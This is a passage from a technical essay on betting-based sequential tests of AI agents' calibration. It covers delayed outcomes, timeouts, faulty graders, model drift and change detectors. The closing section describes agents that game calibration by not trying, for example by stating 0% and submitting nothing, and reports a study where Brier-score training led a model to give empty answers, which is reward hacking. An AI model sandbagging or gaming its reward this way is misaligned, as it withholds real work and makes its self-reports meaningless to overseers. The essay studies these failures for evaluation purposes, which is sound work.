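This average is an e-value at any time fixed in advance, but it is not an e-process. In the coin example, suppose the tester stops after day 1 if the outcome is a failure and after day 2 otherwise. After a failure on day 1, the two streams have capital of 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. After a success on day 1, day 2 is also a success, and both streams have capital of 1.5. The expected capital is therefore 1.125, because the tester stops just before a loss that can already be foreseen from day 1's outcome.

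Arnold and colleagues prove that the expected average is at most 1 if the tester, after deciding to stop, waits another h − 1 rounds for the pending outcomes. Here, a tester who decides to stop on day 1 must also count day 2. The capital after a failure is then 0.5, and the expected value is exactly 1.

### Rejecting without waiting

A tester who wants to reject immediately can use a different rule, also from Arnold and colleagues. It averages the highest capital that each stream has reached so far and rejects when this average reaches

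e log(h) / α,

where e is 2.718. The proof turns each stream's highest capital into a p-value by taking its reciprocal, which Ville's inequality allows. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, show that the harmonic mean of K p-values is again a p-value after multiplication by e log(K), however the p-values depend on each other. The harmonic mean of the reciprocals is one over the average of the maxima, which gives the rule.

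Arnold and colleagues state the rule for every h above 1, but the theorem covers only three or more p-values. For h = 2, the rule would give a factor of 1.88. A factor of 2 is safe, because the average of two maxima can reach 40 only if at least one stream has reached 40. If the model is calibrated, each stream does so with a probability of at most 2.5%.

The same argument gives a simpler rule for any delay, which is to reject when any one stream reaches h/α. The table compares the two rules at α = 5%.

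| Delay h | Average of the maxima must reach | Or any one stream must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 (with a factor of 2) | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 106 | 140 |
| 12 | 135 | 240 |
| 30 | 185 | 600 |

For short delays, the simpler rule is as good or better, because one successful stream is enough. Averaging helps when delays are long and several streams grow together. Vovk and Wang also calculate that a factor of 2 log(K) is large enough when K, the number of p-values, is at least ten. This lowers the threshold for h = 12 from 135 to about 99. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, which covers forecasts up to 12 months ahead, gives the rule with the larger factor.

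Henzi and Ziegel instead raise the threshold just enough that pending outcomes cannot undo a rejection. Each stream has at most one pending bet, so the tester divides 1/α by the smallest factor that any pending bet could produce. If the model states 90% and the tester bets q = 0.8, the worst case is a success, which multiplies a stream by 0.889. The threshold then rises from 20 to 22.5, compared with 106 under the averaging rule for a week's delay.

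The correction raises the threshold sharply when a single outcome can lose the tester much of the capital. If the tester bets with q = 0.99 against a stated 90%, a failure leaves a tenth of the capital, and the threshold rises to 200. Arnold and colleagues call the correction potentially "very conservative" unless the factors stay well away from zero. Keeping them there requires small bets, which limit how fast the capital can grow.

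Both approaches also need more outcomes because they divide the data into streams. Suppose a model states 90% and is right 80% of the time. Without a delay, the test needs about 68 outcomes. With a delay of seven rounds, if all seven streams grow at the average rate, the averaging rule needs about 105 outcomes per stream, or 735 in total, while Henzi and Ziegel's threshold needs about 490 in total. Usually a few streams grow faster by chance and the test rejects sooner, but still much later than without a delay. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations comparing two forecasters, delays of two and three rounds reduced the betting test's power more than that of the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test with a fixed sample size.

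Averaging within batches can reduce this loss. The tester groups seven consecutive forecasts into a batch and averages their factors, as with repeated attempts at one task. The outcomes of one batch arrive while the model makes the forecasts of the next, so two alternating streams of batches are enough. The tester rejects when either stream's e-value reaches 40. If the outcomes are independent and the tester uses the best stake, rejection takes about 190 outcomes. If all seven outcomes in a batch always agree, it takes about 1,160, so interleaving single rounds is better when nearby outcomes are closely linked.

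None of these rejection rules produces a number that the tester can report as an e-value at any time. To get one, Choe and Ramdas apply their adjuster to each stream's highest capital and average the results. In a simulation with h = 3, this gave more evidence than the only earlier method that also produces an e-process, but less than the average of the maxima divided by e log(h). The adjuster is therefore useful for reporting evidence but worse than the rules above for deciding whether to reject.

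### When one answer arrives sooner than the other

Delays often vary, and they may depend on the outcome. Suppose a model answers 20 unrelated questions in January of the form "will X happen by December?" and correctly gives each a probability of 30%. If X happens in March, the answer is known in March, but a "no" is certain only at the deadline.

Suppose a model gives each of 20 questions a 0.3 probability of "yes", and a tester bets q = 0.5 and updates the capital whenever a question settles. Each "yes" multiplies the capital by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, so after six early "yes" answers the capital is 21.4 and the test rejects. But six is the expected number of "yes" answers out of 20 if the model is calibrated. If the other 14 questions settle as "no", each multiplies the capital by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and it finishes at 0.19.

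If every "yes" arrives before the deadline, this tester rejects whenever at least six events happen, which has a probability of 58% for 20 questions and above 99.9% for 50. Each stated probability is correct, but every question that settles before December settles as "yes".

The tester should instead settle each question at its scheduled date, so that a "yes" from March enters the capital in December, together with the "no" answers. If the questions might be related, the tester should then average the 20 factors. That average cannot exceed 1.67, so a single deadline can reveal little. Questions with staggered, short deadlines are more useful.

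The tester can still count early answers if the model updates its probabilities. The tester can then bet on the revisions, as with the steps of an episode, and settle every question each month at its new probability. Suppose six events have happened by autumn and the model now gives the other 14 a 10% chance each. At q = 0.5, each open question multiplies the capital by 0.81, so the total is about 1.1, compared with 21.4 from the six events alone.

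The same problem arises with a time limit when successful runs finish early and failing runs continue until the limit, as in Lin and colleagues' household tasks. A tester who starts 50 runs in parallel and counts results as they arrive sees too many successes at first. Entering the results in the order the runs started removes this bias, though a slow run can delay the entry of later results. The tester must still choose each bet without knowing that run's result.

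*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a related problem. Most anytime-valid methods assume that cases come in a fixed order, but in an experiment the treatment can change which participants have an outcome by a given date, so the order depends on the treatment.

A variable delay is harmless if it carries no information about the outcome. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) studies human audits of automatic scores, where results come back from a queue. Its guarantees still hold if the delay is independent of the outcome, given what was known when the tester requested the audit, and if the decision to stop uses only results that have already come back. Independence fails when "yes" answers arrive sooner than "no" answers, and it would also fail if human graders took longer over wrong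 answers than over right ones.

### Runs without an outcome

Suppose an agent states 80% for every task and succeeds on 80 of 100. Ten of its failures are wrong results and ten are timeouts. If the tester drops the timeouts, the success rate becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%. At that rate, a test with a well-chosen bet would reject this calibrated agent as underconfident after about 106 scored runs.

Dropping failed runs can also hide overconfidence. An agent that states 90% but succeeds on 80% of tasks would look calibrated if slightly more than half of its failures were timeouts and the tester dropped them.

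Selecting tasks beforehand does not cause this bias. Henzi and Ziegel allow a test to count only some cases, provided that whether a case counts is known when the forecast is made. A case that does not count leaves the capital unchanged. The tester may therefore leave out a type of task that has often crashed before, or all tasks with a stated probability below 70%. The result then applies only to the tasks that count. Henzi and Ziegel do not consider the timing requirement a severe restriction, since a user can act only on conditions known at the time of the forecast.

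The simplest way to handle timeouts and abandoned runs is to count them as failures. The prompt must then ask for the chance of finishing correctly within the limit, because otherwise the stated probability and the outcome refer to different events.

The tester can safely drop runs whose outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to the agent's work, such as a power cut. But the cause of a crash isn't always clear. A run that exceeds its memory limit may look like an infrastructure fault, even though long and difficult tasks are more likely to exceed the limit. If the tester decides case by case which runs to drop, after seeing which ones crashed, the choice can easily favour one verdict.

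When it is unclear why an outcome is missing, the tester can assume the result least favourable to the bet, which in a test for overconfidence is a success. The recorded capital then never exceeds what it would be with complete data, so the false-alarm guarantee holds whatever the reason. With a stated probability of 90%, a true success rate of 80% and q = 0.8, losing a random 5% of outcomes raises the number of runs needed from about 68 to about 83.

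*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes an audit in which Gao and Zhou treat benchmark scores similarly. They report a range, counting records with insufficient evidence as failures at the lower end and as successes at the upper end.

### Wrong grades

A betting test examines the recorded grade, which may differ from what the agent actually achieved. Suppose a model states 95% and is right 95% of the time, but the grader reverses 5% of all grades at random. The recorded success rate is

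0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

A tester who bets q = 0.905 increases the logarithm of the capital by 0.0171 per task and rejects after about 176 tasks. The evidence that recorded grades fall short of the stated 95% is sound, but the grader's errors cause the shortfall.

Randomly reversed grades pull measured success rates towards 50%. At a true rate of π and a reversal rate of r, the shift is r(1 − 2π), which is zero at 50% and largest in size near 0% and 100%. The same grader can therefore make a model's stated probability look too high at 95% and too low at 5%.

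Many graders err mostly in one direction. For example, software tests that miss bugs will pass bad patches. If an agent states 90%, succeeds on 80% of tasks and the grader passes half of its failures, the recorded success rate is 90% and the calibration test can't detect the overconfidence.

Chen documented a much larger fault of this kind involving τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database. To check a run, the benchmark's scoring function resets the database and carries out the reference solution, but it never restores the state the agent left. The first score is correct, so the benchmark's own program is unaffected. But Chen's evaluation program scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the reference solution.

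Chen repeated the recorded actions of all 4,320 runs on a clean database. The number of runs with a correct final database fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The original scoring had passed 1,244 of the 1,491 runs that failed after the replay, and no run changed from fail to pass. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third.

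The agents did not state probabilities, but one that stated 95% for every run would have looked almost perfectly calibrated under the faulty grades. A calibration test would have needed about 6,000 independent tasks to detect the miscalibration with those grades, compared with about seven with the corrected grades.

A few simple checks can find such faults before a test starts. The grader should pass the reference solution and fail a run in which the agent does nothing. In Chen's study, the faulty database check passed a run in which the agent changed nothing and said goodbye. Grading the same run twice should give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged.

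Chen tested how well checks like these work by inserting seven kinds of fault into three versions of the scoring code. The checks found 54 of 57 distinguishable combinations of fault and version. They missed one fault, a scoring function that hides its own errors, in all three versions. Chen constructed these faults, so the detection rate may not apply to accidental ones.

### Allowing for grader error

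If a small error rate remains, the tester can include it in the null hypothesis. A test for overconfidence only needs to allow for correct results graded as failures, because the opposite error makes the agent look better. Suppose the grader fails at most a share g of correct results. If the agent's true chance of success is at least the stated probability p, the chance of a recorded pass is at least p(1 − g). The tester therefore bets as if the agent had stated p(1 − g), which is the tolerance test from earlier with a margin of gp.

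With p = 0.95 and g = 5%, the tester bets against a success rate of 90.25%. The calibrated model above has a recorded success rate of 90.5%, so the tester's capital no longer grows on average. If a model states 95% but is right only 85% of the time, random reversals of 5% give a recorded success rate of 81.5%. Detecting this overconfidence with the margin takes about 85 tasks, compared with 43 with perfect grades and no margin.

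The limit g has to hold for every kind of task the tester can recognise in advance. If the grader wrongly fails 25% of correct answers in one programming language and none elsewhere, the average across all languages may be only 5%. A tester who knows which language each task uses can still win by betting on failure in that one.

Human checks can show whether the limit is realistic. Suppose people examine a random sample of 72 correct results and find that the automatic grader passed all of them. Then, with 97.5% confidence, the grader wrongly fails less than 5% of correct results. If the tester also requires a capital of 40 instead of 20, the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. The sample supports a limit only on the average error, so a grader that may be worse on some kinds of task needs a separate sample for each kind.

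The tester can also avoid the automatic grader by betting only on tasks that people have graded. The tester must choose these tasks at random, without regard to their outcomes. If the agent states a 90% chance of success and the true rate is 80%, the test still needs about 68 graded outcomes. If people grade one task in ten, the agent has to complete about 680 tasks.

The other automatic grades can still contribute. Let G be the automatic grade, Y the human grade and a the chance that a person regrades the task. In the bet, the tester replaces the outcome with

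- G + (Y − G)/a if a person regrades the task,
- G otherwise.

This value equals Y on average over the random draw, so the factor 1 + λ(p − value) still has an expected value of 1 for a calibrated agent. But if a = 0.1 and the grader wrongly fails a correct result, the value is 10. λ must then be at most 0.11 to keep the factor from going negative at p = 0.9. That limit is about a tenth of the best stake with perfect grades.

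How much this helps depends on the grader's error rate. If the grader reverses 5% of grades, the test needs about 610 tasks and 61 human grades, which is only slightly better than using the human grades alone. If it reverses 1%, the test needs about 380 tasks and 38 human grades.

Regrading only the failures that an agent's developer disputes can make an overconfident agent look calibrated, because it corrects results wrongly marked as failures but leaves those wrongly marked as passes. It is therefore not a substitute for regrading a random sample of results.

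## Models and environments that change during the test

A model or its environment may change during a test that runs for months. Providers replace models, operators edit prompts, tools break, and an agent's memory fills up. Some of these changes are unannounced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from 7 of the 10 providers. The researchers could not confirm most of these, but one provider, Nebius AI, told them it makes changes regularly.

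*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) argues that operators should check each update against their own requirements before accepting it. They can do this only for updates they know about, so they have to rely on the running test to detect any others.

A tester may want to know whether every statement so far was calibrated, whether the system is calibrated on average, or whether its calibration has changed. These questions have different null hypotheses, and a test designed for one can give a wrong answer to another.

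### Was every statement calibrated?

The product of bets tests whether all the stated probabilities since the start were calibrated, whichever version of the model gave them. If every version is calibrated, the usual limit on false alarms holds no matter how often or why the model is updated.

A rejection does not show which version is miscalibrated. Suppose version A states 90% and is overconfident, and bets with q = 0.8 have raised the capital to 15 by the time a perfectly calibrated version B replaces A. A failure in any of B's first four tasks would take the capital past the rejection threshold of 20, and the chance of at least one failure is 34%. The rejection would be correct because A was miscalibrated, but an operator who responded by withdrawing B would be withdrawing a calibrated model.

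To judge B alone, the tester starts a new test at the update, with a capital of 1. The null hypothesis then covers only statements made since the update.

Restarting the test makes sense after a deliberate change to the model, prompt, tools or memory, but less sense when memory grows a little with each task. Detecting a ten-point error at a stated probability of 90% takes about 68 outcomes, so a test that restarts every 30 tasks will rarely detect one.

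It is hard to predict which updates will affect calibration. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a program that reads an agent's partial run and predicts the outcome. Cao applied it to agents it had not been trained on, using 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 coding tasks. The program's calibration error typically differed by 2 to 4 percentage points between two new agents. But its confident predictions of success were about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and its confident predictions of failure were about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. Cao could not reproduce either exception on a second benchmark, partly because there was too little data. These probabilities came from a separate program rather than the agents themselves, but the results suggest that switching to a new agent can have almost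 no effect on calibration or make it much worse.

Every restart is another chance of a false alarm, so a series of restarts needs the same kind of correction as a test of several prompts. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, describe two ways to share α:

- **With a known maximum of R tests**, each gets α/R. For ten versions at α = 5%, every test needs a capital of 200, which takes about 119 outcomes in the example with a stated 90% and a true rate of 80%.
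- **With no known maximum**, test number r gets 6α/(π²r²), where π is the usual constant 3.14. These shares add up to α however many tests there are. The first test then needs a capital of 33 and about 79 outcomes, while the tenth needs 3,290 and about 182.

An operator who only needs each version's test result to be reliable on its own can run every test at the full 5% level, but should then expect false alarms for up to one in 20 calibrated versions.

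Dubey and Huo avoid restarting the test by carrying a single betting capital through every replacement of the model or its document collection. They monitor a service that returns a set of possible answers to each question, and they count a miss when the set omits the correct one. Each configuration of the service has its own certified limit on the miss rate, and they bet the capital on misses exceeding the current limit. Only the certificates for these limits have to share an error budget. In replays of stored model scores with a total budget of 5%, the alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change.

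An operator should not carry corrections over from one model to the next. In one case, a weaker model replaced a stronger one. Setting the new model's answer threshold from fresh data kept the miss rate at 8.9%, below the 10% target, but using the old model's scores raised it to 15.4%.

### Is the system calibrated on average?

A single bad week can justify rejecting the claim that every stated probability was calibrated, but that may not be what a user cares about. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who scores slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, even though the rival is clearly the better choice.

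Average calibration is a weaker requirement. Let π now be the true chance of an outcome given the past record and the stated probability p, so that p − π is the overconfidence of one statement. A system is calibrated on average if these differences average zero over the test period. To test for overconfidence, we use the null hypothesis that the running average of p − π is zero or less after every task.

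The adaptive bets from earlier sections are not valid for this null hypothesis. Suppose an agent always says 80%, while its true chance of success alternates between 90% and 70%. Its average overconfidence is −10 points after the first task, 0 after the second, and never positive. But a tester who notices the pattern can bet only on the even tasks, using q = 0.7, and the capital then reaches 20 after about 213 tasks. The capital grows because the tester bets only when the agent is overconfident, so its growth is not evidence that the agent is overconfident on average.

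A valid test has to give the agent credit for its underconfident statements. Choe and Ramdas do this for differences between two forecasters' scores, with a process that also works here. It relies on Hoeffding's lemma, which covers any quantity X that averages zero and stays within an interval of length 1:

expected exp(λX) ≤ exp(λ²/8).

The difference π − Y is such a quantity, since it is either π or π − 1 and averages zero. The factors exp(λ(π − Y) − λ²/8) therefore have an expected value of at most 1 given the past record, and their running product Lₜ is a fair or losing game. The tester cannot compute Lₜ because π is unknown, but can compute

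Mₜ = exp(λ × sum of (p − Y) − tλ²/8).

Since p − Y = (p − π) + (π − Y), Mₜ equals Lₜ times exp(λ × sum of (p − π)). Under the null hypothesis, that factor is at most 1 for any λ above zero, so Mₜ never exceeds Lₜ. Mₜ is therefore an e-process, and the tester can reject the null hypothesis when Mₜ reaches 20.

If the average overconfidence is Δ, the logarithm of Mₜ grows by λΔ − λ²/8 per outcome. Growth is fastest at λ = 4Δ, where it equals 2Δ² per outcome. For a stated probability of 90% and a true rate of 80%, this growth is 0.02, so the test needs about 150 outcomes, compared with 68 for the product of bets.

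Most of that disadvantage comes from the term λ²/8, which allows for outcomes as variable as coin flips. The product of the factors 1 + λ(p − Y) avoids it and is also valid for the average, provided λ is the same for every task. Each factor has expected value 1 + λ(p − π), which is at most exp(λ(p − π)), so the same argument applies. A stake of λ = 1 is always allowed and multiplies the capital by p after a success and by 1 + p after a failure. With this stake, the test in the example again needs about 68 outcomes.

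The tester can no longer bet more on some tasks than on others. A stake of 1 is also too large for some errors. If the model states 50% and is right 40% of the time, the capital shrinks in a typical run. A tester who doesn't know the size of the error can split the starting capital among several constant stakes.

Testing for an average error in either direction takes two such tests, one for overconfidence and one for underconfidence, each with a threshold of 40. The tester can't replace them with a single null hypothesis that the running average is always exactly zero. As Choe and Ramdas point out for score differences, the average can be zero after every round only if every difference is zero, so that null hypothesis would be the same as sequential calibration.

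Averages are slow to reflect a recent change. If a model is ten points underconfident for 500 tasks and then ten points overconfident, its average overconfidence stays at or below zero for another 500 tasks, so a test for average overconfidence has nothing to detect until then.

### Has calibration changed?

The product of bets can also be slow to detect a change. Suppose a model states 90% and is right 90% of the time for 200 tasks, while the tester bets q = 0.8 throughout. The logarithm of the capital falls by 0.037 per task on average, which reduces a starting capital of 1 to typically 0.0007. If the success rate then drops to 80%, the capital has to make up this loss before it can reach 20. Detection takes about 233 tasks after the change, compared with 68 if the capital were still 1 when the rate dropped. If the model is calibrated for 1,000 tasks before the change, detection takes almost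 900.

A tester who learns q with the tally rule loses far less capital during the good period. But the tally then contains 200 outcomes at the old success rate, so q adjusts slowly and detection still takes somewhat under 200 tasks.

If nobody knows when a change might happen, the tester can open a new account before every task and add up the balances. Each account bets on all tasks from its opening onwards, so the ones that open near the change have lost little. If Eₜ is the factor from the bet on task t, and every account starts with 1 unit, the total follows a simple rule:

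Mₜ = Eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1).

This total is not an e-process, because the tester keeps adding money. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, call it an e-detector, meaning a non-negative process whose expected value, whenever the tester stops, is at most the expected number of tasks up to that point. Suppose the tester raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000. The total is then at least 1,000, so if the model stays calibrated, the expected number of tasks before a false alarm is also at least 1,000.

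This guarantee limits how often false alarms happen, but one is still practically certain on a long enough run of calibrated statements. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give a bound for shorter periods. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first m tasks is at most m/1,000, or 5% for the first 50 tasks. A threshold of 20 would guarantee only that the first false alarm takes at least 20 tasks on average.

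To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the tester can give the accounts starting amounts that add up to at most 1, such as 1/(t(t + 1)) for the account opened before task t. The total is then an e-process, and the usual threshold of 20 applies. But later accounts start with very little money, and Shin and colleagues note that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

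The table gives approximate detection times, measured from the change and assuming no earlier false alarm. The tasks are independent, the success rate drops from 90% to 80%, the model always states 90%, and q is 0.8.

| Test | Change after 200 tasks | Change after 1,000 tasks | Guarantee for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product from the start, threshold 20 | 233 | 894 | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm |
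| Accounts with shrinking starting amounts, threshold 20 | about 200 | about 280 | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm |
| Accounts that all start with 1, threshold 1,000 | about 60 | about 60 | At least 1,000 tasks on average before a false alarm |
| New product at a known update, threshold 20 | 68 | 68 | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm per test |

For a service that runs indefinitely, limiting the frequency of false alarms seems more practical. An operator who can investigate one false alarm every few thousand tasks gets much faster detection. A 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm suits a decision that is hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a product.

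Another option is to keep a single account and restart it at 1 whenever it falls below 1. Shin and colleagues call this an e-CUSUM detector, after a method from industrial quality control. With the same threshold, it never raises an alarm sooner than the sum of all accounts does, so they recommend the sum.

They tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that had been losing by at least one point per game on average. They wanted to detect when the team improved to winning by more than one point on average, and chose a threshold of 1,000 so that false alarms would be more than ten seasons apart on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. The method did not assume that games were independent or equally difficult. An e-detector built from bets on stated probabilities does not need to assume this about an agent's tasks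 either.

### A change from one error to another

The detectors above test for a change from calibrated to miscalibrated statements. An operator who already knows that a model is overconfident and corrects for it may want an alarm only if the size of the error changes. The null hypothesis is then that calibration has been stable, whether good or bad.

Saha and Ramdas build detectors for this case. For statements of "90%", the tester would run an e-detector against each constant success rate and raise an alarm only when all of them have reached the threshold. A model that has always been right 80% of the time passes, because the detector for 80% stays low. If its success rate drops to 60%, eventually no single rate fits the whole record, and the tester raises an alarm.

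Such a detector needs enough data before the change to learn what was normal. It also cannot have a finite average delay if its chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 5%. Suppose the success rate drops from 85% to 75% after 500 tasks. A model that had been at 75% from the start would count as stable, so the detector must raise no alarm on at least 95% of such records, however long they run. Any 500 outcomes at 85% could also have come, with some small probability, from a model at 75%. The detector therefore has some chance of never raising an alarm after the drop, which makes the average delay infinite. The average delay can be finite if the tester limits only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever raising one.

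The basic version assumes independent outcomes, but Saha and Ramdas also describe a version for outcomes that each depend on the previous one. This version would suit the agent whose tool outages last for several tasks. Its null hypothesis is that the chance of success after a success and the chance of success after a failure both stay constant over time, so ordinary outages would not count as a change.

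### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, March 2026) introduced PITMonitor, which tests whether a model's calibration is stable using the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT is the probability that a forecast gave to values up to and including the actual outcome. If a forecast gives a 30% chance that the temperature will be at most 12 degrees, and it is exactly 12, the PIT is 0.3. When forecasts are calibrated, their PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many PITs near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts were too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they were too wide.

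To compute a probability integral transform (PIT) for a yes-or-no outcome, the tester has to add some randomness. After a stated 90%, a failure becomes a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and a success becomes one drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1. If the true success rate is 80%, PITs below 0.1 are twice as common as they would be if the model were calibrated, and the others are 0.89 times as common. These are the same factors as in a direct bet with q = 0.8. When stated probabilities vary, the tester can't tell from the PIT alone which probability the model stated, so a direct bet can use more information.

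PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among all the earlier ones. If the PITs are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, every rank is equally likely. The method converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1 and bets that it will fall where previous numbers have tended to fall, using a histogram with 100 bins. The resulting factor eₜ enters the running total

Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), with wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)).

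Mₜ is the sum of accounts that each start with less than the one before. After t tasks, 1/(t + 1) of the original unit has not yet been bet. On a stable stream, Mₜ plus this reserve is a fair game that starts at 1, so the chance that Mₜ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. A small neural network, calibrated on the data before the change, made the forecasts. PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread in three steps.

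ADWIN, an established drift detector that compares averages within a window of varying length, did better on this benchmark. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of the streams and had average delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases. However, that false-alarm rate was measured over 2,500 cases and is not guaranteed for an unlimited stream. Four of the other six detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams, although Farran ran them all with default settings.

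PITMonitor's null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent and their distribution is stable, not that the model is calibrated. A model that always states 90% and is consistently right 60% of the time passes, because nothing changes. An alarm can go off when a model becomes better calibrated, or when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model is calibrated when it states 60% but overconfident when it states 90%. If users start to ask more of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, the distribution of PITs changes, even though each stated probability is as reliable as before.

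Dependence alone can also cause an alarm. A tool outage causes a cluster of failures, which may look like a new distribution. If outages are a normal part of how the system works, nothing has changed, but the 5% limit no longer applies. Farran acknowledges that the guarantee relies on independence, and the benchmark data were designed to be stable before the change. For agents that share tools or memory across tasks, a direct test of the stated probabilities is safer.

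PITMonitor may also miss late changes. An account opened at task 2,500 would have to grow about 125-million-fold to raise an alarm by itself. Meanwhile, each new PIT joins the group that later PITs are ranked against, so the new distribution gradually starts to look normal.

### Crises in inflation forecasts

The clearest evidence on how calibration changes over time comes from economics. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (August 2026), Grob, Daniele and Ziegel used nine methods to produce monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the Euro Area and Switzerland, looking 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They tested calibration by fitting a flexible curve to past probability integral transforms (PITs) and betting that the next PIT would follow it. For comparison, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each complete set of PITs.

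Many of the failures came during crises. Bayesian vector autoregressions, a family of models, became badly overconfident in the United States during the 2008–09 financial crisis, and their running e-values rose to between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶, depending on the model and the horizon. Yet the full-sample test did not reject calibration for forecasts one month ahead. In the Euro Area, a different model's one-month forecasts looked well calibrated for a decade, but its e-value began to rise sharply in late 2022, after inflation had surged, and ended near 10⁷. The full-sample test gave a p-value of 0.815 because a few bad months had little effect on the overall distribution.

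Nine methods, four horizons and three regions gave 108 combinations to test. Even if the tester splits a 5% false-alarm limit equally among them, an e-value of about 2,200 is enough to reject, so testing many combinations does not explain these findings.

The type of model that failed in the Euro Area in 2022 also failed outside a crisis. Its US forecasts in the 1990s were too wide, and the e-value rose to about 10,000. In the early 2000s its forecasts were too narrow, and the e-value fell because the bets were still based on the earlier error, as had happened with the Schwerin wind forecasts. The two errors cancelled out in the full sample, where the p-value was 0.97.

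The betting test also missed some problems. For a simple forecast that assumes no change in US inflation, the full-sample test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005 at longer horizons, while the e-values gave much weaker evidence against calibration. When forecasts are made several months ahead, the tester must split the data into interleaved streams, which reduces the test's power.

### After an alarm

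An alarm comes after the change, so the operator still has to work out when it happened and what caused it. Farran estimates the time by finding the starting point after which the data are least consistent with a stable stream. For abrupt changes the estimate was off by 1.2 cases on average, but for the change that spread in steps it was off by about 1,839, because it tended to fall at the largest step instead of the first. Xie suggests that an alarm could trigger recalibration, human review or the suspension of a feature, and warns that old calibration guarantees may no longer hold.

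Many teams use a language model as a judge, and an update to the judge can make an unchanged product look worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes changes in the judge from changes in the product by using a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of these answers, and a second betting test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human scores has changed. A change in the product cannot affect this test, because the answers stay the same.

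If the test of the judge raises an alarm before the main test does, or within a set number of steps afterwards, the method reports that the judge changed. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another as the judge, the method identified this in all 60 runs. When the judge received a stricter scoring prompt, which also affected the main test, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test on a moving window of recent scores, a common practice, gave false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

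A calibration test can use the same safeguard by regularly regrading a fixed set of finished runs with known outcomes. The tester has to regrade often enough to detect a faulty grader before it causes a rejection in the main test. If the grader and the model change at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change only to the grader, so the operator should repair the grader and then test the model again.

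## Agents that influence the outcome or know the test

An agent that states its chance of success and then does the task influences the outcome it forecast, unlike a weather forecaster. People can be in the same position. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists measure calibration by asking, for example, a bridge player whether she will win the current hand, which depends partly on how she plays it.

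The e-value stays valid in such cases because the null hypothesis is only about the chance of success given the past record and p, whether that chance comes from luck, skill or the agent's own choice. But an agent that controls part of the chance can be calibrated in ways that a weather forecaster can't.

### Calibrated by not trying

If an agent reports 0% for every task and submits nothing, every task fails and each bet multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(0 − 0) = 1, so the capital stays at 1. The capital also stays at 1 if the agent accepts only tasks it is sure of, reports 100% and always succeeds. An agent that can solve every task could also report 50% and toss a fair coin to decide whether to submit a right or a wrong answer. Someone betting against it can't expect to profit without seeing the coin.

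Training can lead a model to influence the outcomes it predicts. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a small model that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained it further with a reward based only on the Brier score, the squared difference between stated probability and outcome. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and expected calibration error became perfect.

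The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true chance. It does not reward a high chance of being right in itself. If a model states its true chance p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where lower is better. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it tries, and no penalty if it gives up and states 0%.

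Damani and colleagues fix this by adding a point for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest statement is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so giving up never pays. A model trained this way answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.03. Training for correctness alone had left an error of 0.37.

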